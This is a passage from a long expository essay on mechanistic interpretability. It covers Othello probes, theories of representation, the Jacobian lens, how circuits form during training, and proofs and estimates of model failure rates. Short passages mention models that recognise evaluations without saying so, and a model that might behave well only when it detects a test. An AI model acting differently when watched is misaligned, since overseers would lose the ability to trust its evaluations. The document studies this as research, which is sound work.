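Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the non-linearity came from labelling discs as black or white. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

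Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but can't multiply one by the other, so it fails on colour even if the network stores both numbers perfectly.

With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, compared with 75.0% for black and white. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong property. The new labels also made edits simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves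 or only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network could compute these labels.

The encoded board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty tiles are legal moves. But editing the encoded board still works late in the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network still uses it.

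The evidence for information and use is strong. It also meets Ramsey's demand, because if we change a tile, we can predict the effect by working out which moves would be legal on the new board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on the game and report that the models learned very similar board features, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture.

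The evidence for misrepresentation is less complete. Researchers can edit the activations so that they represent a disc as "mine" when the moves make it "yours", and the network then chooses moves that suit the wrong board. This shows that the network's board can be wrong, but here the researchers caused the error. Harding's test would start from illegal moves that the network chooses without an edit. The network trained on random games makes very few, but Li and colleagues also trained one on championship games, and that network's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. If probes showed that the network represented a tile wrongly before such a move, and correcting that tile led it to choose a legal move, misrepresentation would explain the mistake.

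### Snow or wolf?

In the Othello experiments, we know what the board should be, but usually it is harder to say what a state represents, and therefore when it is wrong. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have several answers, and they disagree about cases like the following.

Suppose every wolf in a network's training photographs stood on snow, and no dog did. One of the network's neurons activates when a photograph shows snowy ground, and this raises the score for "wolf". When we show the network a husky on snow, the neuron activates and the network classifies the husky as a wolf. Did the neuron misrepresent anything?

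| Theory | What fixes the content | Verdict on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | what causes the state and what it causes | unclear: snow causes it, but it leads to "wolf" |
| Selected function (Karen Neander) | what the state was selected to respond to | it represents snow, correctly |
| Selected function (Ruth Millikan) | what had to be true for the parts that use the state to do their job | it represents a wolf, wrongly |
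| Exploitable relations (Nicholas Shea) | the relation that explains how the system succeeds at its task | probably a wolf, wrongly |
| Deflationary (Frances Egan) | our purposes in describing the system | either, depending on what we want to explain |

Neander and Millikan both appeal to selection, which here happens through training instead of evolution. Neander looks at how a system produces a state, and Millikan at how other parts of the system use it. For Shea, a state may represent something by correlating with it, or a set of states may represent things by sharing their structure, as points on a map do. In our case, the neuron's correlation with wolves explains why the network classified its training photographs correctly, so Shea's theory seems to favour "wolf". For Egan, the scientific theory specifies only which mathematical function the neuron computes, and words like "snow" and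 "wolf" are a gloss that helps us relate the function to the world.

Harding's experiments can't settle the dispute because the same result fits both interpretations of the neuron. If the neuron represents wolves, switching it off corrects its error and improves the network's answer. If it represents snow, it was already correct, and the mistake lies in the later weights, which link snow to wolves. Harding avoids the problem by defining representation relative to a task that the researcher chooses. This definition is reasonable if we want to repair a network, but a claim about what a state represents is then incomplete until we name the task.

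### Do language models represent truth?

Choosing the task is especially hard when researchers claim that a language model represents whether statements are true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect a model's beliefs. Some of these probes were trained on statements labelled true or false, but they did badly on versions of the statements containing "not", although a probe for truth should handle negation.

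They also examined a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation the probability p⁻, and minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the right-hand term stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. But the probe can satisfy both terms by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Truth is such a property, and so is "most people would accept this" if people accept one statement in each pair and reject the other.

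Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They argue that training a system to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, because keeping track of what is true might help it predict. In a later paper they propose that a representation of belief should be accurate and coherent, work in the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

To call a state accurate, we need to know what would count as an error. Suppose a state is active for a popular myth, and the model then repeats the myth. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a language model doing this is predicting text well by its own standards, so it isn't misrepresenting anything. If the task is to predict what people write, the state may correctly represent "people say this". If later training rewarded the model for accurate answers, we have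 more reason to say that the state represents "this is true" and is wrong about the myth. Most current models have had both kinds of training, so "the model believes the myth" may be neither true nor false until we specify which task we mean.

### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers without choosing a property in advance. They describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the residual stream h would change the stream at the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J, called the average Jacobian, and then compute

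lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that normally turns the final stream into scores for words, norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and reads h as if it were already in the final layer's format.

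When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the stream, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs, and that the swap did not work only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

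This is good evidence that the model uses the state, and suggests that the state does more than prepare the model to say "spider". But like the Othello edits, the exchange turns a correct output into a wrong one. Harding's test for misrepresentation would require a question that the model gets wrong, a lens readout showing the wrong animal, and a correction that fixes the answer.

A readout alone doesn't show whether the content it displays has a causal role in the task. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the content shown in the lens had no causal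 role in that task.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Models can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of each line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer.

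Averaging might also make the lens miss things. Imagine that a language model encoded Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" but had words only for colours. Strengthening "mine" would make the model more likely to say "black" on black's turns and less likely on white's. The average effect would be about zero, so "black" wouldn't appear in the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and works out how non-linear effects and activations that aren't normally distributed make the two differ. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the average. Their version of the lens mostly discards these positions, and in preliminary tests it found intermediate steps more reliably.

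Others have begun to use the lens to study what models recognise or believe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it to look for signs that a model recognises an evaluation without saying so. It measures how much probability the lens gives to each of its lists of words about evaluation or deployment, averaged over a range of layers. The range comes from the results of Gurnee and colleagues, so the researchers couldn't choose the layers that best fit their own data. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses the lens to study how Minerva-7B handles questions that presuppose something false. It concludes that the lens is more useful for reading the model's states than for changing them, partly because erasing the direction for "false" made 3 of 25 answers worse.

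*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put false statements in a model's prompt and counted how often words about falsity appeared in the lens. The lens showed no sign that the model took the statements to be false. This is weak evidence of belief, because the model might have registered the falsehood in a form the lens can't detect, as it did with the length of a line. Exchanging concepts would be a better test. If the prompt says that a museum is in Rome and the model believes it, "Rome" should appear in the lens when someone asks which currency or language a visitor will need. Exchanging "Rome" for "London" should then change both answers.

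## How a mechanism arose in training and what that explains

Neander's and Millikan's theories of content depend on what training selected a state to do. We can ask about the history of any part of a network, including parts that don't represent anything. In 1984, Wesley Salmon introduced the distinction between etiological explanations, which give a history, and constitutive ones, which describe present parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon concentrated on the etiological kind, and Craver and other new mechanists developed the constitutive kind. An etiological explanation can be very short. For example, smoking can explain why someone has lung cancer even if we leave out how smoke damages cells.

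The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction in 1961, when he asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire flew south on 25 August. The proximate causes were shorter days and a sudden drop in temperature, which acted on the bird's body. The ultimate causes were evolutionary, because warblers eat insects and those that stayed for the winter would have starved.

The two distinctions don't match exactly. The cold weather helped cause the flight, so it belongs in an etiological explanation, but Mayr counted it as a proximate cause. Training also changes one network gradually instead of selecting among many networks, so it resembles a bird's growth as much as the evolution of its species.

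Explaining how an induction head works takes different evidence from explaining why a model has one. To learn how it works, researchers ablate the head or patch its inputs in the finished model. Explaining why the model has one requires knowing what would have happened if training had gone differently. Researchers can examine checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, or change something and train the model again. Someone could understand all of the head's arithmetic and still not know whether it formed because of novels or computer code in the training data.

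### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. The paper measures in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (natural-logarithm units). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 and then stayed there. At that level, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

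Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models never developed them and never got much better at in-context learning. Over that period, the models that did develop them got better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Coincidence in time is weak evidence. The models might have learned to combine layers at that point, which would have made induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector, called a key, from each earlier position. An induction head needs the key for a token to carry information about the token before it, which normally takes an earlier layer. The researchers let each head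 mix neighbouring keys directly:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than before.

They also ablated heads in smaller models and found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in those without MLP layers. The ablations show what produces the ability in a trained model, while the experiment with keys shows what allowed it to develop. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

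Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training data responsible for induction heads. They estimated how much each example pushed a head towards behaving like an induction head. Then they retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out or repeating up to a tenth of the examples. Leaving out the most influential examples delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with random examples made little difference. Many of the influential examples were repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of gibberish.

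In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. This is better evidence than timing alone, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in some other way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

The influential training examples better explain when induction heads form than why the model has them at all. The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the changes to the training data, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Examples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others. The data can therefore explain why a model has induction heads without explaining why a particular head became one.

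### A circuit that forms before test accuracy jumps

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle learned to answer new sums long after it had learned its training sums, a pattern called grokking. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

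The researchers already knew that the finished network uses five frequencies, so they could test for them at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only those five frequencies in its scores. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when they remove those frequencies.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | high | falls | high |
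| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network came to depend on the five frequencies even for sums it had memorised. Its answers to new sums improved only when it also lost the memorised solution. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to drive this. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or another way of discouraging complicated solutions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned other operations from group theory.

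Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues needed the constitutive explanation first. They could describe the gradual change, but they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

Other circuits may form less gradually. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes that the last step in forming a circuit requires all its parts to line up at once, and that having only some of them brings no benefit. Part of the evidence is that a model's performance on the relevant task stays almost perfectly flat before this step. But the loss on new sums was also flat while the addition circuit was forming, so a flat curve can't by itself rule out hidden progress.

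### Just-so stories about finished networks

Naomi Saphra argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers who study only finished models are prone to just-so stories. Europeans once thought that a bird felt honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick, and only realised that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird once they understood evolution. A pattern in a network might be a vestige of an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone in evolution, or a side effect that was never useful. Interventions can also mislead researchers, because they put the network in states it wasn't trained to handle.

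One reply is that the weights alone determine how a network responds to every input, ablation and patch, so two networks with the same weights work the same way however they were trained. The cuckoo example supports this reply, since counting the surviving chicks would show that the host was losing out, though evolution explains why the host feeds the cuckoo's chick. Saphra accepts that some claims need no history and that causal claims need interventions, but recommends repeating an analysis on several checkpoints because it takes little extra work.

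*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) shows how a just-so story could arise. It examines how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In the fully trained Pythia-1b, this choice depends mostly on 18 neurons and one attention head in layer 13. Replacing their activations with averages removes 78% of the model's preference for the right verb.

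The model did not learn agreement by developing the layer-13 head. It already got 99% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it relied on two heads in layer 15. The layer-13 head had become the most important by step 18,000, and many of the neurons that had fed the main older head came to feed this one. The leading heads also changed in ten versions of a smaller Pythia model. Yao and colleagues don't know why. These changes don't undermine their account of how the layer-13 head carries number from the subject to the verb in the finished model.

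This reorganisation is easy to miss if we ask only when circuits first appear. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that most attention circuits in three models of about a billion parameters formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. A component can also lose one of its functions as training continues. In the small transformers studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training, but by the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

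### What a component is for

A heart pumps blood and makes throbbing sounds, but we usually call only pumping its function. On the etiological account in *Function and Teleology*, this is because pumping explains why animals have hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces this approach to Larry Wright, who held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Selected-effects theories apply the idea to natural selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticise the selected-effects account in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), but call it the most widely accepted etiological account of function.

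Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its causal role, meaning whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. A drawback is that nothing can malfunction on this view, since a heart that can't circulate enough blood doesn't have that function in the first place.

In a trained network, a selected effect would be an effect of a component that led training to strengthen or keep it. Suppose we train one distance network and write another by hand with exactly the same weights. Every experiment gives the same result on both, so h1 has the same causal role in each. In the trained network, h1 also has a selected function if training strengthened it because it helped produce correct distances. The handwritten network was never trained, but Wright could still give its h1 a function, because the programmer included it for what it does.

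If we set each of the six weights to 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, the network has a 1 in 32 chance of computing distances. In a network that does, h1 has no function on either historical theory, although it does exactly the same thing. Causal roles are enough to explain how these networks produce their outputs. Selected effects explain why a part is there and give a sense in which it can fail, but a user who wants distances can also call a wrong answer a mistake without knowing the network's history.

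By-products are harder to classify. In Nanda's network, the vectors for the numbers contain six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network appear to make significant use of only five. The sixth seems to have little or no causal role in how the network adds. It may be a vestige of something that helped earlier in training, or just a side effect. We can't tell which by ablating it in the finished network, but we could ablate it at each checkpoint and see whether the loss ever rises.

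Weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per epoch unless the loss gradient counteracted it, so a component with no effect on the training loss would lose more than 99% of its size in 5,000 epochs, and training lasted 40,000. The sixth frequency therefore probably does affect the training loss, though perhaps only slightly, because the training rule amplifies weak signals.

A by-product can be useful to people. Doctors use heart sounds to diagnose disease, and a monitoring program could use a neuron that is active before a certain kind of answer to predict that answer, even if the neuron doesn't affect it. Providing this signal isn't the neuron's selected function, and it is a causal role only if we count the monitoring program as part of the system.

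### Predicting the effects of further training

Two networks with identical weights can respond differently to further training. Many training rules keep a running average of past gradients, which isn't stored in the weights. Suppose that for each weight w, with current gradient g, the rule is

m becomes 0.9m + g

w becomes w − 0.01m

When g is zero, the handwritten network's weight doesn't change if it starts with m = 0, but the trained network's weight changes by 0.009 if it still has m = 1 from earlier steps. The difference disappears if developers reset the trained network's m to 0.

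A network's past affects its further training only through its current weights and such stored values. Someone who knew both, along with the training rule and the coming data, could in principle predict how training would continue without knowing the network's history. But researchers can't work this out without running the training, and a circuit describes only a small part of the weights, so evidence about how training shaped the network can improve their predictions.

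A network can lose its general solution if it continues training on too few examples, even if that solution already gets them right. Vikrant Varma and colleagues predicted this "ungrokking" in 2023, and their experiments confirmed it. Memorising needs more weight for each extra example, while a general circuit needs about the same weight however many there are. Suppose that in Nanda's network memorising needs one unit of weight per sum and the general circuit needs 1,000 in total. Weight decay then favours the general circuit for 3,800 sums and memorising for 500. The prediction came from a theory of why training favours one circuit over another, which a description of the finished circuit doesn't include.

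The order of the data can matter too. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports an experiment that began training with 1.2 billion tokens chosen to help a circuit form, without changing the training data as a whole. The model still did better on held-out text after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens.

Saphra cites work by Charles Lovering and colleagues on fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Researchers can learn more about the model's later behaviour from the fine-tuning data together with how easily a probe can extract a feature at the start than from probing the model at the end.

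A circuit can also become less important without anyone intending it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B on the task of choosing between two names. For most of the first stage of training, the model's performance depended heavily on a circuit shared across examples, which scored 50% to 70% on a measure of how necessary it was. After a final stage on selected data, it scored only 9% to 13%. An explanation based on that circuit could therefore be correct at the end of the first stage but explain little about the finished model.

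## Guarantees for all inputs and evidence for typical ones

Even a correct explanation of a finished model rests on experiments with a limited number of inputs. Whether it supports a claim about safety depends partly on what someone claims about all the others. A worst-case claim covers every input x in a set S:

for every x in S, error(x) ≤ δ

A typical-case claim concerns a distribution D, such as the requests that users send in an ordinary week:

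P(the model fails on x, when x is drawn from D) ≤ p

For the algorithm that rounds numbers down to whole tens before adding them, the largest error of 10 is a worst-case figure and the average error of 4.5 is a typical-case one. A proof can support either kind of claim, so "worst-case" doesn't mean "proved".

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. That rate is acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for failures that could kill people.

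Establishing such a rate also takes a lot of testing. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

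Errors in an explanation also add up. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, each of which correctly describes the model on 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are correct on about 60% of inputs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps fail on the same input, to 95%, if all ten fail on the same inputs.

All these rates depend on D. If a new distribution makes every input at most k times as likely as it was under D, the failure rate can rise to at most kp. With k = 1,000, a rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in a thousand. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can send a single input that makes the model fail every time after finding it, however rare it was in ordinary use.

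### Proving that a model finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate some small transformers are. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

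There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so you can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. But each number added to the list multiplies the computation required by at least 64.

The researchers found that the head in these models attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. On the list (3, 40, 12, 7), nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the head raises the score for 40.

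Knowing how the model is put together shortens the proof. Gross and colleagues show that the model must get (3, 40, 12, 7) right if it gets two simpler groups of lists right. Every list in both groups includes 40 and ends in 7. The first group uses only the numbers 40, 7 and 3, and the second uses only 40, 7 and 12. They therefore need to consider only three different numbers at a time, even for longer lists.

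Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three. They use the fact that the head attends only weakly to numbers well below the largest, and assume that whatever it copies from them does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| runs the model on every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| checks three numbers at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% |
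| uses the whole mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, but combines worst cases crudely | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from a general problem with adding up separate worst cases. For example, let f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The lowest possible value of f + g is −1, because the two terms in y cancel. If we minimise f and g separately and add the results, we get −11, because we set y to 0 in f and to 1 in g. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average part of g, −10y, into f before minimising.

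Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter when the simplified account of attention was closer to what the model did. The guarantee could therefore serve as a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require choosing between zero and average ablation. But it also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the proof, since the same mechanism yielded a guarantee of 35% or 70% depending on a trick in the proof.

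These proofs are about accuracy on randomly drawn lists, which measures typical-case performance. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 790,000 lists.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is that small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose there are 100 errors of 0.01, each positive or negative. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why the errors won't all have the same sign, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation.

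### What has scaled since

Researchers have used proofs to compare rival explanations of other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that had learned operations like modular addition, and turned two accounts of them into proofs. One account gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. The other, in which a neuron has the same activation for every member of certain sets of inputs, left so much unexplained that its guarantees were useless.

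A person had to design each of these proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. The proof bounds the error ε at each layer l using the error at the layer before:

ε(l) ≤ K × ε(l − 1) + new error at layer l

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two activation vectors. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 10.23. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

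Much of the error arose because several features affected the same neuron. Penalizing these overlaps raised the largest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed activations almost as well as before.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make worst-case claims about GPT-2. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen were about pathogens, but after a slight rewording they were about workplace culture. Across five families of models, the average overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a change was 37% to 79% when one word was replaced with a synonym, and 13% to 54% when a language model rephrased the whole sentence.

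These attacks can't rule out worse failures than the ones they find. To set an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff used verification software to bound the autoencoder's largest error anywhere in a region of activation space around each sentence. Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to reduce this bound lowered it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay active throughout the region. Part of the reason may be GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior does.

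The guarantee may not cover every paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff built each region from the activations of paraphrases they had tried, and they did not prove that every other paraphrase leads to a point inside it. To connect the guarantees from layer to layer, they would need larger regions, about five times as large for layer 6.

Others have certified narrower properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends observations about attention on one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which Ladner and Althoff describe as work on vision models, presents a way to find circuits with provable guarantees.

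### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to avoid accumulating worst cases by not requiring proof. It works on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming independence until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mark Xu of ARC discussed these arguments with Filan (2023) as a possible way to define, and so detect, unusual causes of a network's behaviour.

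In the distance network, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden neuron is positive half the time, so if we presume they are independent, both should be positive 25% of the time. If we then learn that h2's input is always the negative of h1's, we revise the estimate to zero. A valid proof never needs such revision. We can also deduce the average output without running the network. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 2, so each neuron averages 1/√π, and the output averages 2/√π, or about 1.13.

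Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts such deductions with ordinary testing. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible ones, and a simple argument suggests that its average output should be 0. A tester would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument that the other inputs produce similar outputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator would need that explanation to raise its estimate to 1. This approach makes sense if a model might behave well only when it detects a test, though it looks perverse for most other purposes.

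ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The explanation might be as unreadable as the weights. If so, someone with an epistemic view of explanation would deny that it explains anything, but it could still support a safety claim if the estimates were accurate.

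The method has worked on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) passes means, covariances and more complicated statistics from layer to layer, as in the calculation above. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

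Trained networks are much harder, because the estimator has to account for the structure that training creates. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind and has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Trained structure may also be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code tells you nothing you couldn't learn from its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC hopes to record the structure while training creates it.

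In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says good explanations of networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* liked the ideas but wanted ARC to use them to test the assumptions behind other interpretability work rather than seek a universal theory.

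### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest score on random inputs. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the chosen tokens got the highest score between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about four billion runs.

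Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 10,000 times as likely, the output is counted as 1/10,000 of an occurrence each time that input produces it. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real vectors into about four billion artificial ones.

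Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if someone can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

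*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. It also notes that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while the method of pairing parts tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each give a probability of one in a billion. Their method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the pairing method can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

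These experiments cover single tokens and artificial inputs, not plans or conversations. Still, accurate estimates of very small probabilities would narrow the gap between evidence for typical inputs and guarantees for all inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often a model fails on a distribution wide enough to include any input it might receive after deployment. Suppose the distribution gives equal weight to all 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If the failure rate is below 1 in 10⁹⁴, no string of that length makes the model fail, which is a worst-case claim. A proof of such a rate would be a guarantee, but an estimate would have to be extremely precise to distinguish one failing string from none.

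### Showing that details don't matter

If errors shrank from layer to layer, worst-case bounds would be much easier to get. In the crosscoder formula, if K were ½ and each layer added an error of 0.01, the total error could not exceed 0.02, however many layers there were.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to find out when fine details fade in this way. They borrow from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at different scales. To study a magnet, for example, a physicist can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with one average, work out how the blocks affect each other, and repeat. Influences matter at large scales if they grow with each repetition and don't if they shrink.

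The obvious scale for a magnet is distance, but a network may have several candidates. In a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, the scale could be the amount of noise, because overall shapes survive more noise than textures do. In a language model, it could be the length of a stretch of text, because the topic changes more slowly than the grammar. Feature splitting also gives dictionaries a scale, but researchers impose it by choosing the dictionary's size. Greenspan and colleagues want to find scales that belong to the model itself.

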